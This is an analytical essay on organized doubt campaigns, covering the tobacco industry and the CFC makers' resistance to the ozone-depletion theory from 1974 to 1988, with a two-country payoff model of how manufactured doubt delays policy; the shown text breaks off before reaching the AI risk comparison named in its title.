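# Organized Doubt Campaigns over Ozone and Climate Evidence, and Whether the AI Risk Dispute Resembles Them

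## How evidence changes governments' payoffs and how organized doubt interferes

An organized doubt campaign is a funded, coordinated effort to make a scientific finding seem less certain than the evidence warrants, in order to prevent or delay policy. Two series of such campaigns concerned the atmosphere. From 1974, the makers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chlorine compounds then common in aerosol cans, refrigerators and foams, disputed the theory that these chemicals destroy the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. From the late 1980s, coal, oil, power and car companies, their trade associations and a small group of scientists disputed the evidence that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels warms the climate. Governments limited CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and soon agreed to phase them out. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set their first binding limits on greenhouse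 gases, but these limits covered only developed countries and achieved much less.

It is hard to tell how much the campaigns contributed to that difference. Cutting emissions costs money, and every country benefits from cuts that others pay for, so governments had reasons to hold back even without lobbying. Doubt is also an ordinary part of science, and the term "manufactured uncertainty" covers only the doubt that an organized campaign produces, not researchers' own uncertainty.

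### Two countries and one finding

Suppose two countries emit the same pollutant and nobody yet knows whether the harm is severe or negligible. Each country can cut its emissions at a cost of $10 billion. If the harm is severe, a cut by either country saves each of them $40 billion. If the harm is negligible, a cut saves nothing. A government that puts the probability of severe harm at p therefore expects each cut to save its country $40p billion. A government's payoff from a choice is what it expects to gain or lose, given its beliefs and the other government's choice.

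When p is 0.1, a cut costs the country that makes it 10 and is worth 4 to each country, so a country that cuts alone loses 6. If both cut, each pays 10 and gets 8, a loss of 2. With that belief, doing nothing is the sensible choice even for two governments that trust each other completely.

Now scientists report a finding that is nine times more likely if the harm is severe. Of 100 cases like this one, ten would involve severe harm and ninety would not. The study would give this result in nine of the ten severe cases and nine of the ninety harmless ones. Half of those eighteen cases are severe, so p rises to 0.5. Each cut is now worth 20 to each country, so a country gains 10 if it cuts alone and 30 if both cut. Neither government needs a treaty, because each gains by cutting whatever the other does. The finding changed the governments' belief about the harm, but not the danger of the pollutant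 or the cost of cutting it.

Suppose next that a campaign persuades both governments that the study was poor, and that a faulty instrument or some other overlooked cause would have given the same result in about 45 percent of the harmless cases. The finding is then only twice as likely in severe cases as in harmless ones. Nine severe cases remain against roughly forty harmless ones, so p is about 0.18. A country that cuts alone now loses 2.7. If both cut, each gains 4.5, but each would gain more by not cutting while the other did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating, although all would be better off if all cooperated. Left to themselves, both governments do nothing.

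| What governments believe | p | Cost of a cut | Payoff if it cuts alone | Payoff if both cut | Payoff if only the other cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the finding | 0.1 | 10 | −6 | −2 | 4 |
| Finding at full weight | 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Finding discounted by a campaign | 0.18 | 10 | −2.7 | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| Finding accepted, cost exaggerated | 0.5 | 25 | −5 | 15 | 20 |

If neither country cuts, each gets zero in every row.

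Joint cuts benefit a government once its estimate of the probability of severe harm, p, passes 0.125, and cutting alone does once p passes 0.25. A government that starts at 0.1 will pass 0.25 only if it judges the finding more than three times as likely under severe harm as otherwise. A campaign can therefore stop a government from cutting alone without convincing anybody that the pollutant is safe. Ministers who raise their estimate from 0.1 to 0.18 can honestly tell voters that they take the science seriously, though 0.18 is still too low to justify cutting alone.

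A binding treaty would still help both governments, since both gain if both cut. But the gain has shrunk from 30 each to 4.5, and the work of negotiating, inspecting each other's factories and punishing violations would reduce it further. The campaign also doesn't have to work in both countries. If only one government discounts the finding, the other cuts anyway and gains 10 instead of 30, so much of the damage from doubt spread in one country falls on its neighbour.

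This example overstates the power of evidence, because with many countries each one gets a much smaller share of the benefit from its own cut. If the saving is 15 instead of 40, the two governments face a prisoner's dilemma even when they give the finding its full weight. A government that cuts alone loses 2.5, while each gains 5 if both cut. Free riding is then enough to stop a country from acting alone, even without a doubt campaign. Doubt changes joint cuts from a gain of 5 each to a loss of about 4.5 each, which removes the reason for a treaty.

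### Belief, perceived cost and time

Besides changing what governments believe about the science, an interested party can try to raise the perceived cost of a cut. Suppose governments fully accept the science, so that p stays at 0.5, but come to think a cut costs 25. A country then expects to lose 5 by cutting alone, while joint cuts would still gain each country 15, so the dilemma returns. Any perceived cost above 20 makes cutting alone look like a loss, and above 40 even joint cuts look like one. Smaller changes to belief and cost can have the same effect when combined. If a campaign gets governments to treat the finding as five times likelier under severe harm, and to put the cost at 15, a country that cuts alone expects to lose 0.7. Both changes are fairly modest, and neither would stop a country from cutting alone without the other. *Advocating inaction* (Brulle 2022) documents that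 the Global Climate Coalition, an American industry alliance against mandatory emission limits, argued both that the science was uncertain and that cuts would be costly. It may have used both arguments because they reinforce each other.

The remaining target is time. Both CFCs and carbon dioxide accumulate, so damage continues after emissions stop. Suppose each year's emissions from a country stay in the air for ten years and, if the harm is severe, do 4 in damage to each country in each of those years, for the same total of 40 as before. If both governments wait five years before cutting and the harm is severe, each country suffers damage of 120 during the wait. After the cuts, damage continues at 40 a year for five more years and takes another four to die away, which adds 280. If the pollutant washed out within a year, the damage would stop when the emissions did.

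Each country has saved 50 by waiting but, at p = 0.5, has taken on expected damage of 200. Accumulation also undermines the argument that governments can wait to act until the harm appears, because in the first year each country suffers only 8 of the 80 in damage that the year's emissions will eventually cause it.

A careful government might reasonably wait if cutting means building plant that nobody can resell and a decisive study is due next year. The case for waiting is weaker when a government can begin cutting, keep funding research, and stop if the harm turns out to be negligible, having lost 10 for each year of cuts. Delay is an attractive goal for a campaign because arguing for it requires no position on whether the harm is real. The campaign can ask for more research, which scientists usually want too.

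The cigarette maker Philip Morris delayed a US Environmental Protection Agency risk assessment on secondhand smoke for two and a half years, until December 1992, using political and administrative tactics under the name "sand in the gears" (Landman and Glantz 2009).

### The tobacco precedent

Cigarette companies are the best documented early case because lawsuits and leaks put their internal papers into public archives, but they did not invent the method. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* reports that sugar producers set up a research foundation in 1943, eleven years before the tobacco companies' equivalent began work, and that the tobacco body hired the sugar foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett.

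In December 1953, after two studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. PBS's *A Council of War* dates the meeting to the 15th, and Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* dates it to the 14th. According to a record kept by the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton and quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1994), the manufacturers had previously met only at dinners honouring some industry leader, and they now wanted an "entirely 'pro-cigarettes'" campaign, for which the firm would hire the staff and pay out the money. In a memo of 24 December, which PBS also reproduces in part, the firm's staff called the cancer link "a serious problem of public relations".

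On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They promised to fund research jointly, under a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" and an advisory board with no interest in the industry. They also told readers that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer. Another of their arguments closely fits the two-country example. They wrote that statistics linking smoking with the disease "could apply with equal force" to many other aspects of modern life. If the companies were right, researchers would be no more likely to find such a link if cigarettes cause cancer than if they do not, so the finding should not change anyone's mind.

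The research body, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, lasted until a 1998 legal settlement required it to dissolve. The Justice Department (2003) alleged in its racketeering case against the companies that the council had been a front. Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against the companies in 2006 and dated the start of their conspiracy to the Plaza meeting, as CNNMoney (2006) reported.

The most famous sentence in this history, "Doubt is our product", comes from a 1969 proposal by marketing staff at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson to put editorial text about smoking and health into cigarette advertisements. They considered doubt the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and of "establishing a controversy". SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* offers only an educated guess that the main author was Robert Pittman, a brand marketing supervisor.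 The company later developed such advertisements for its Kool brand and tested them on focus groups. The sentence records what one company's marketing staff thought they were selling to the public, and it may not reflect the plan of the whole industry.

A 1972 memo by Fred Panzer, a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, comes closer to describing a plan. It describes a single strategy that the industry had used for nearly twenty years in litigation, politics and public opinion: "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". SourceWatch's *Roper Proposal* quotes Panzer calling it a "holding strategy", a fair description of a campaign to gain time. On the memo's second page, excerpted in *Creating Doubt About the Health Charge*, he complained that the industry was losing public opinion, which shaped the beliefs of judges, juries and elected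 officials.

Tobacco is an imperfect model for ozone and climate because a country that restricts smoking gets most of the benefit itself, so its government does not need to wait for its neighbours. The papers show companies trying to influence beliefs and delay action, but they provide little evidence about how doubt affects governments when free riding is already a problem.

### Telling manufactured from honest doubt

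In *The science of spin*, Goldberg and Vandenberg (2021) compared the tobacco, coal and sugar industries, the pesticide maker Syngenta, and the Marshall Institute, a think tank that disputed climate science, along with scientists close to it. They listed 28 tactics and found five in every case: attacking the design of studies, recruiting reputable supporters, misrepresenting data, using exaggerated language and influencing government. They take these five as the strongest sign that doubt is manufactured. But they chose all five cases because each was already well documented as a manufacturer of doubt. Without a comparison group of honest disputes, their study can't show how often sincere critics use the same tactics, and sincere critics certainly attack study designs and look for eminent allies. Goldberg and Vandenberg acknowledge that they could not always establish intent.

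Their definition also requires someone to misrepresent facts deliberately, so it is narrower than the definition of manufactured uncertainty above. A campaign can manufacture uncertainty with well-chosen true statements. Four questions come closer to identifying such campaigns. Do the campaigners' public statements contradict what they know in private? Do they hide who funds them? Do they repeat claims that researchers have refuted? Do they hold evidence of harm to a stricter standard than evidence of cost?

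Private papers are the most telling evidence because they bear directly on belief. In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, wrote a memo summarizing the US Surgeon General's forthcoming report on smoking and assessing the damage it might do to the industry. PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo* treats it as evidence that top executives knew of the dangers by the early 1960s. But this test depends on somebody leaking papers or suing. The Brown & Williamson papers reached researchers from an anonymous source, from Congress and from the files of a former British American Tobacco officer, according to *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995). The test also misses campaigners who have come to believe their own line. In a companion to the 1969 proposal, company staff said they aimed to remove the "false conviction that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer", which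 matched what the industry was saying in public. Nor does a memo expressing worry in one laboratory prove that the board shared it.

Funding is easier to trace. Sponsoring, publishing and criticizing research is expensive, so the European Environment Agency expects industry to dominate such efforts. The warning sign is concealed funding. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* describes how J. J. Boddewyn edited reports on the bans for the International Advertising Association in 1983 and 1986 without disclosing his ties to the industry. In a 1989 journal article, he admitted that he was biased, having been a paid expert witness for tobacco companies. But checking for concealed funding misses campaigns that are open about it, such as the 1954 advertisement, which listed the companies behind it and their presidents. The check can also cast suspicion on the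 wrong person, since a scientist who conceals a grant may still be right, and may have held the same opinion before receiving it.

Testing for repetition of refuted claims requires a date after which a claim counts as refuted. For smoking, a reasonable choice is 11 January 1964, when Surgeon General Luther Terry released the report that had worried Yeaman, as the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke* describes. Brown & Williamson spoke of a "false conviction" five years later. But in January 1954 it was at least arguable that authorities disagreed about the causes of lung cancer, so the test helps little at the start of a dispute, when doubt is most useful to campaigners. Campaigners can also change the subject. When studies in the 1980s and 1990s showed that cigarette smoke harmed non-smokers, tobacco companies hired more scientists to find flaws in the new studies,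 as Hazards' *Spin cycle* relates. Some honest people also repeat refuted claims out of stubbornness.

The last test, uneven standards, corresponds most directly to the two-country example. Someone who demands certainty about harm but accepts a single consultant's forecast of cost pushes p down and the price up. Certainty about harm is rarely available because researchers cannot deliberately expose people to a suspected poison and must study exposures that have already happened, as a Project Syndicate commentary on manufactured uncertainty points out. British American Tobacco's head of research conceded in 1976 that demanding scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay", according to a magazine account in ColdType's *Issue 139* (2017). Philip Morris's research chief, Helmut Wakeham, had written in 1970, "We are interested in evidence which we believe denies the allegations".

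There can be honest reasons, however, to demand stronger evidence of harm than of cost. Engineers can often estimate the cost of a new process more reliably than epidemiologists can estimate the extent of a disease, and a government has some reason to ask for stronger evidence of harm before spending money it cannot recover. If a campaign never mentions cost, as in the 1954 advertisement, the two standards cannot be compared.

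The tests also become usable at different times. A newspaper reader in 1954 could see who had paid for the "Frank Statement", but had to wait ten years, until the Surgeon General's 1964 report, to know that its main scientific claim was wrong. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, researchers published the first studies of the companies' internal papers in 1995, forty-one years after the advertisement.

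## CFC manufacturers against the ozone theory, 1974 to 1985

### The theory and what nobody had yet observed

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule, and most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 50 kilometres up. It absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that burns skin and can cause cancer. In June 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a paper in *Nature* arguing that CFCs would destroy part of this ozone.

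The ozone theory concerned CFC-11 and CFC-12, the most common spray-can propellants. Manufacturers worldwide made about 0.8 million tonnes of them in 1972. James Lovelock, a British scientist, had built an instrument that could detect a few parts per trillion, and he had found both gases in air far from any source. The total in the atmosphere roughly matched all that industry had ever produced, so nothing seemed to be removing them.

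Molina and Rowland examined the ways a gas normally leaves the air. CFCs barely dissolve in water, so rain does not wash them out and the oceans absorb little. They hardly react with anything, which is why they were safe to use in kitchens. Sunlight in the lower atmosphere does not break them down because they are transparent to the wavelengths that get through the ozone layer. The molecules therefore drift for decades, and some rise above 20 kilometres, where short-wave ultraviolet light that does not reach the lower atmosphere splits off a chlorine atom. Molina and Rowland estimated that the gases last between 40 and 150 years.

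The freed chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide. The chlorine monoxide then reacts with a free oxygen atom, forming another molecule of ordinary oxygen and releasing the chlorine atom, which can then repeat the process. Science News' *Freon* reported that Rowland expected each chlorine atom to remove thousands of ozone molecules.

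The cycle pauses when a chlorine atom takes hydrogen from methane and becomes hydrogen chloride, which does not destroy ozone. Hydroxyl, a reactive fragment of water, can break up the hydrogen chloride and free the chlorine. Chlorine leaves the atmosphere for good only when one of its compounds sinks into the lower atmosphere and rain carries it down. The damage from a tonne of CFCs therefore depends on how much of the chlorine is active at any moment and how much is bound in inactive compounds such as hydrogen chloride. Chemists spent the next ten years revising their estimates of this split.

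CFC emissions at the 1972 rate would eventually raise the atmospheric concentration to between 10 and 30 times its existing level. Gas already released would keep rising into the stratosphere for years, so ozone loss would grow for a while even if every factory closed.

In 1974 the ozone theory rested on a calculation. Molina and Rowland combined laboratory measurements with a simple model in which air mixes only up and down. They had measurements of CFCs in the lower atmosphere, but none of chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere. Nobody had observed any loss of ozone, and nobody could have expected to, because the estimated loss was small compared with natural variation. In October 1975 Physics Today gave the official American estimate of the loss so far as up to 1 percent, possibly 2. One percent is about three Dobson units, the usual measure of the layer's thickness. A chart in *Stratospheric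 ozone depletion* (Rowland, 2006) shows that natural ozone levels differ with season and latitude on a scale running from 250 to 450 units.

### The industry's case for waiting

DuPont, the American company that sold CFCs as Freon, had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. It and its competitors were already paying for research on CFCs before Molina and Rowland published. The early work included Lovelock's measurements, as well as experiments in Montreal showing that energetic ultraviolet light could break the molecules apart. According to *The Future of Fluorocarbons* (Ward, 1976), a DuPont chemist's talk to a perfume and cosmetics audience, the companies had concluded by early 1974 that the environmental effect was negligible and expected the chlorine to end up harmlessly in the sea.

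After the paper appeared, the companies expanded the programme through their trade association, the Manufacturing Chemists Association. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, a history of DuPont's strategy, put the total at $3 million to $5 million over several years. Ward put spending at more than $1.5 million for 1975 alone and expected it to exceed $5 million in three years. The money went to university scientists, and some of their findings supported the theory. By mid-1976 Ward accepted that some data were compatible with CFCs reaching the stratosphere and releasing chlorine there.

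CFC manufacturers disputed the claims that CFCs reached the stratosphere and that they destroyed ozone there. Harold Schiff, an atmospheric chemist, recalled that the companies "challenged the theory every step of the way", in a passage quoted by Skepticblog's *Reflections on another environmental debate* (2012). Both claims were fair to question in 1974, and the industry helped pay for some of the research that answered those questions.

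DuPont asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years while the research went on. Ward gave the most careful version of the argument. If governments waited until 1978 and the theory proved right, he said, the extra ozone loss from all the world's CFC use would be 0.5 percent, too little to detect. It would peak in the mid-1980s and then recede. Aerosols sold in the United States would account for just over 0.1 percent, and he compared the added ultraviolet light to what a person would get by moving eight miles south.

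The figures were reasonable if the studies settled the matter by 1978 and every country then stopped, but DuPont could guarantee neither. If two years of waiting added half a percent, ten years would have added about 2.5 percent on the same calculation. *The Skeptics vs. the Ozone Hole*, a critical account by the meteorologist Masters, reports that until 1987 industry and government officials kept asking for another three years, which Molina called "the sliding three years".

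In a New York Times advertisement on 30 June 1975, DuPont said that if "reputable evidence" showed a health hazard, "we are prepared to stop production of the offending compounds". Its officials made similar pledges elsewhere, and the later dispute was partly about whether DuPont kept its word. The advertisement did not say whose evidence would count as reputable or how large a hazard would be enough, so DuPont could decide for itself whether the conditions had been met. EIA's *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster* quotes another full-page advertisement from that year, in which the company wanted more facts "before a valuable industry is hypothesized out of existence".

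DuPont asked for years of measurement before anyone accepted the estimate of harm, but offered its estimate of the cost of action without comparable measurement. A DuPont spokesman estimated that industry tied to CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed more than 200,000 people. Masters, drawing on a later book, gives the same $8 billion but 600,000 direct jobs. Both sets of figures describe the size of the trades that used CFCs, but the cost of a ban is only what those trades would lose by switching to something else. That loss is much smaller if, for example, a deodorant maker can put its product in a pump bottle.

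The industry wanted the same imbalance in law. Ward said the industry supported federal legislation that would require an agency to find probable harm before restricting CFCs. That rule is defensible for most products, but CFCs stay in the air for a century, and the rule would let emissions continue while the harm was debated.

### Speaking tours and a remark in the trade press

Hill & Knowlton, the public relations firm that had organized the cigarette makers' response in 1953, also worked for the CFC companies. In 1975 it arranged a month-long American speaking tour for Richard Scorer, a British scientist who had written books and edited a journal on pollution. Scorer called Molina and Rowland "doomsayers" and said that "the only thing that has been accumulated so far is a number of theories". Molina replied that Scorer was good at attacking but had never published a scientific paper on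 the question.

Scorer may well have believed what he said. He objected to environmental alarm in "The danger of environmental jitters", a New Scientist article from June 1975 listed in All Our Yesterdays' *June 26, 1975* (2024). But American audiences took him for an independent expert, and his connection with the aerosol industry came out only later, according to SuperSummary's study guide to *Merchants of Doubt*, Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's history of organized doubt campaigns. Hiding a scientist's sponsor is enough to make his doubt look more widely shared than it is, even if he is sincere.

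The industry also suggested that volcanoes put more chlorine into the stratosphere than CFCs did. Volcanoes do emit chlorine, and the companies set up a research programme to measure it, but they described the results as inconclusive. Skepticblog reports that the industry still kept the claim in its publicity campaign, which is harder to defend than raising the question.

The best-known remark from the campaign is reported second-hand. Greenpeace (1997) reports that the 16 July 1975 issue of the trade magazine Chemical Weekly quoted the chairman of DuPont's board calling the ozone theory "a science fiction tale...a load of rubbish...utter nonsense". Masters gives the same date but calls the magazine Chemical Week. EIA, an environmental campaign group, attributes the phrase "pure science fiction" to "a senior DuPont official".

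Greenpeace and Masters are both critics of DuPont. Neither names the speaker, and the dots in the quotation show that someone shortened it. DuPont's chairman in July 1975 was Irving Shapiro, a lawyer. He thought the chemical industry's habit of publicly resisting environmental laws was counterproductive, and in 1976 he sent a senior colleague to help Congress draft a law on toxic chemicals. The remark would have come about two weeks after the company's pledge in the New York Times. Shapiro could still have made it, since executives are often blunter with the trade press than in advertisements. The remark is weak evidence of what DuPont's scientists thought. Ward's talk, which set out the theory and its gaps in order, is better evidence.

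### Why the campaign lost on aerosols

The first big defection was by a customer, Johnson Wax, which made household products. In June 1975 it announced at a news conference that it would stop using CFCs as propellants. Other consumer companies followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the market moved even faster than the politicians.

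The customers' interests differed from DuPont's. A company that sells furniture polish loses little by changing the propellant and may lose buyers if it does not. A worried shopper did not need to know whether the theory was right, since a roll-on deodorant cost no more than a spray. In the terms of the two-country example, switching was worthwhile even if p was quite low, because it cost almost nothing, so a campaign that only lowered p could do little to prevent it.

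About a dozen states considered bills on CFCs in 1975. Oregon banned CFC aerosols, and New York required a label on them. The industry opposed state laws, arguing that only the federal government had the expertise to assess the science and that a national or international approach was better. That year a federal task force called the theory a legitimate cause for concern and recommended restrictions if the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, confirmed its assessment.

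The Academy issued its report in September 1976 after a delay, and accounts of its conclusions differ. Skepticblog calls them clear-cut and devastating to the industry. New Statesman (2012) describes them as significantly weakened, and notes that the next day's New York Times reported the Academy as recommending a curb on aerosols, while a Washington Post headline said it opposed a ban. The Academy expected an eventual ozone loss of between 2 and 20 percent, most likely 7 percent, a range wide enough to support either headline.

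Federal agencies went ahead with a phase-out of non-essential aerosol uses. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted the ban in 1978, and it was fully in force by the spring of 1979. DuPont complained that the schedule "leaves us without a short-term replacement for aerosol products", but Ward had wanted decisions to wait until 1978. The industry failed to prevent restrictions on aerosols, but the federal timing was close to what it had asked for.

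Most other large producing countries did not join the American ban on CFCs in spray cans. European governments rejected it, and companies such as Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries went on selling CFCs for that use. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American manufacturers lost 20 percent of the global market because of the ban. Overcapacity at home kept their prices flat in real terms for more than a decade. This experience led DuPont to insist that any further controls be international. That position suited its interests, but it was also scientifically sound, since CFCs released in Europe do as much harm to the ozone layer as those released in the United States.

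### Why the Academy's estimates rose and fell

Masters lists the Academy's estimates of the most likely eventual ozone loss as 7 percent in 1976, 16.5 percent in 1979, 5 to 9 percent in 1982 and 2 to 4 percent in 1984. Opponents of regulation cited these changes, which the campaign did not cause, as proof that the science was too unsettled to act on.

Rowland and Molina made the first revision themselves. Early in 1976 they found that chlorine monoxide can combine with nitrogen dioxide to form chlorine nitrate, which stores chlorine until sunlight breaks the compound up. Chemists had left this reaction out of their models. Masters reports that including it lowered Rowland and Molina's estimate of ozone loss from between 7 and 13 percent to about 7. For a few weeks the reduction looked even larger, and the Observer in London announced that the aerosol scare "may be over". Two months later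 Rowland discovered a mistake in his calculations, but by then newspapers had moved on. The New York Daily News asked who would listen to scientists who had been "crying wolf". Rowland and Molina had published a result that weakened their case, as honest scientists should, and it helped their opponents more than anything Scorer said.

The later changes came mostly from hydroxyl, whose concentration Molina and Rowland had said in 1974 was known only roughly. Hydroxyl releases chlorine from hydrogen chloride, so more hydroxyl means more active chlorine and less ozone. In the late 1970s laboratory chemists found that one of the reactions that produce hydroxyl runs much faster than they had assumed. With the new rate, the models' estimate of ozone loss more than doubled. In the early 1980s chemists found that nitric acid and a related compound remove hydroxyl from the lower stratosphere faster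 than expected. The models now left more chlorine inactive, and the estimate fell. Further remeasurements lowered it again.

Small errors mattered because the models combined so many reactions. Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, counts at least 192 chemical reactions and 48 light-driven processes in the stratosphere, and most models used about 150 or fewer of these. The forecasts also depended on the assumed growth in CFC use. Projected health effects were 90 percent greater if use grew 2.5 percent a year than if it grew 1.2 percent.

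So a government that expected less from controls in 1984 than in 1979 was responding to evidence. Even in 1976, before most of these revisions, officials outside the American industry were asking for time. That April, according to the record at UK Parliament, the British government told Parliament that continued use at 1973 rates would remove at most about 8 percent of the ozone layer in about a century. It compared the extra ultraviolet light to moving from northern England to the south coast, said it would be better able to decide in two or three years, and asked manufacturers to look harder for other propellants. Britain had a large CFC producer, so its caution was partly self-interested. But its estimate was close to the Academy's and described the full long-term effect, whereas Ward's eight miles covered only the effect of a short delay in one country.

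The companies used this uncertainty one-sidedly. Ozone loss could also have turned out worse than predicted, but DuPont's advertisements did not dwell on that possibility. Ward said in 1976 that the new chemistry was expected to reduce the calculated impact still further, but the Academy's next estimate was more than twice as high. Molina and Rowland had also warned that they had calculated only reactions between gases and that almost nothing was known about chlorine on the surface of particles. The models of the early 1980s still left out reactions on particles, which turned out to matter greatly over Antarctica, where British scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985.

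Greenpeace's case study *Du Pont* quotes the company as saying in 1979 that "no ozone depletion has ever been detected". This was true, but the quoted sentence omits a point Ward had made in a talk three years earlier. He acknowledged that the predicted loss would be difficult to detect among large natural variations, and concluded that measurements showing no loss did not refute the theory and only set an upper limit on the loss. Researchers would probably have found nothing whether the theory was right or wrong, so the lack of a detected loss was little reason to doubt it.

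### The Alliance and the end of substitute research

In 1980 the EPA, relying on the Academy's estimate of about 16 percent, proposed to extend controls from aerosols to other uses and eventually to ban CFCs. DuPont helped organize the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which brought together the major producers and companies that used CFCs. It was better placed than the industry's earlier groups, such as the Aerosol Education Bureau and the Council on Atmospheric Sciences (both mentioned in The Oxford Scientist). Johnson Wax had given up CFCs easily, but the makers and owners of refrigerators and air conditioners had billions of dollars' worth of equipment designed to use CFCs, so this time the customers sided with the producers.

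The proposal failed, but the Alliance probably deserves little of the credit. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that a lobbying organization was no longer needed to discourage regulation. Public interest had faded once CFCs disappeared from American spray cans, and the Reagan administration, which took office in January 1981, had little sympathy for the wider controls that some EPA staff wanted. The Academy's new estimates then removed much of the scientific case for the proposal.

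During the same years DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes, and the company and its critics explain this differently. It had begun looking for them in the mid-1970s. Hydroxyl in the lower atmosphere attacks CFC molecules that also contain hydrogen, so most of them break down before they can carry chlorine to the stratosphere. Ward reported in 1976 that DuPont had formulated all the major aerosol products with two such compounds, although one was flammable and he saw no good reason yet to abandon CFC-11 and CFC-12.

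Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". DuPont made a similar argument in a position statement of September 1986, when it changed its policy. It said it had published findings in 1980 that several alternatives were safe for the environment and suitable for some uses, but that neither the market nor regulation had given anyone a reason to develop them. The company defended its earlier requests to wait by saying that it had expected answers fairly soon, that measurements had shown no lasting change in global ozone, and that world CFC production had stayed below its 1974 peak through 1983.

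Greenpeace says DuPont suspended the research once Reagan took office because it knew there would be no pressure for immediate action. Both accounts say that DuPont stopped because nobody was going to force customers to pay more, but they differ on how far DuPont was responsible for that. Heckert called the price gap one of "the market realities". Regulation would have changed those realities, and DuPont had helped to found the organization that opposed it.

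DuPont's reasons for delay also supported one another. In 1980 it could fairly argue that no good replacement existed for CFCs in refrigeration, and while governments accepted this, nobody had a commercial reason to finish developing one. In 1986 DuPont estimated that safety tests, new factories and redesigned equipment would take about five years. If it had continued its replacement programme through the early 1980s, much of that work could have been complete when the evidence from Antarctica arrived.

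## Why CFC makers accepted controls, 1985 to 1996

### The ozone hole and the proposal for a freeze

In May 1985, British scientists reported in *Nature* a steep springtime loss of ozone over Antarctica, based on measurements their stations there had made since 1957. Chemists had expected ozone to thin slowly as chlorine built up, and none had predicted a loss this large or fast. They disagreed about whether industrial chlorine or a natural change in the atmosphere had caused it.

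Maxwell and Briscoe call the discovery a "political trigger" and argue that the word "hole" drew attention that a declining trend never could have. In the spring of 1986, American environmental groups demanded immediate cuts in CFC production. Lee Thomas, the new head of the EPA, said society could no longer risk experimenting with the atmosphere. Careful officials also had reason to worry before anyone knew what caused the hole. If chlorine was responsible, the models had left out something important, and the Academy's reassuring 1984 estimate of 2 to 4 percent ozone loss was probably too low.

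Growth in CFC production gave DuPont another reason to reconsider. By the mid-1980s refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had more than replaced the lost aerosol sales, and the industry expected production to keep growing by several percent a year. In June 1986 Joe Steed, the environmental manager of DuPont's Freon division, and Mac McFarland, an atmospheric scientist at the company, reviewed the science using these higher production figures. Their models and assumptions were similar to those in a 1985 report by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). In almost every scenario they tested, growth in CFC production caused significant ozone loss. They concluded that production should stay at its existing level, and senior management agreed.

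DuPont then worked to win over CFC users through the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, and let the Alliance announce its support for international limits first. DuPont announced its own support in September 1986. It still called the uncertainties large and saw no immediate danger from current emissions. It was concerned about growth, because all the models now predicted significant ozone loss if emissions rose to three to five times their current level. At 3 percent growth a year, emissions triple in about 37 years, and at 5 percent in about 23. Nobody knew what growth rate was safe, and finding out might take decades, so the company thought it prudent to limit emissions in the meantime.

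DuPont now argued for acting despite the scientific uncertainty it had cited in the 1970s as a reason to wait, explaining that it no longer expected answers within a few years. That was a reasonable basis for the change, but it had applied since 1978, when the delay DuPont first asked for ran out.

The Antarctic hole's influence on the decision is harder to establish. The environmental campaigner Peter Montague reported that a DuPont spokesman had cited a 40 percent drop in ozone over the South Pole, but DuPont's written statement did not mention Antarctica, only global measurements.

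### From Montreal to the phase-out

Formal treaty negotiations began in December 1986. The American government initially sought a 95 percent cut in CFCs. The EPA wanted this within about a decade, while DuPont preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years. On 16 September 1987 the negotiators adopted the Montreal Protocol, which committed industrial countries to halving CFC production from its 1986 level by the end of the 1990s. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed. DuPont supported the treaty, though it still said the science justified a limit on CFCs but not an immediate reduction.

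Proof of what caused the Antarctic ozone hole came just after the Montreal Protocol was signed. *Ozone layer loss worst on record* (The Press, New Zealand, 1987) describes NASA scientists presenting results from Antarctica about two weeks after the signing. Research aircraft had detected the chlorine monoxide that the ozone theory predicted. WMO dates the proof that man-made chlorine and bromine cause the hole to this research campaign, although the NASA scientists thought it premature to speculate about the rest of the world. By then DuPont had supported international limits for a year.

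The Antarctic results did not change DuPont's position either. On 22 February 1988 three senators, Robert Stafford, Max Baucus and Dave Durenberger, challenged the company to honour its 1975 pledge to stop production if CFCs proved harmful. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*, the chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March. He repeated the pledge but wrote that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions".

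Eleven days later the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists assembled by NASA, published its findings. According to the panel's summary, available from NOAA, the American weather and oceans agency, average ozone between 30 and 64 degrees north fell by 1.7 to 3.0 percent from 1969 to 1986. Hundreds of millions of people lived in that band, which runs from about the latitude of New Orleans to that of Iceland. The measured winter loss was between 2.3 and 6.2 percent, roughly three times the 0.8 to 2.0 percent that most models had predicted.

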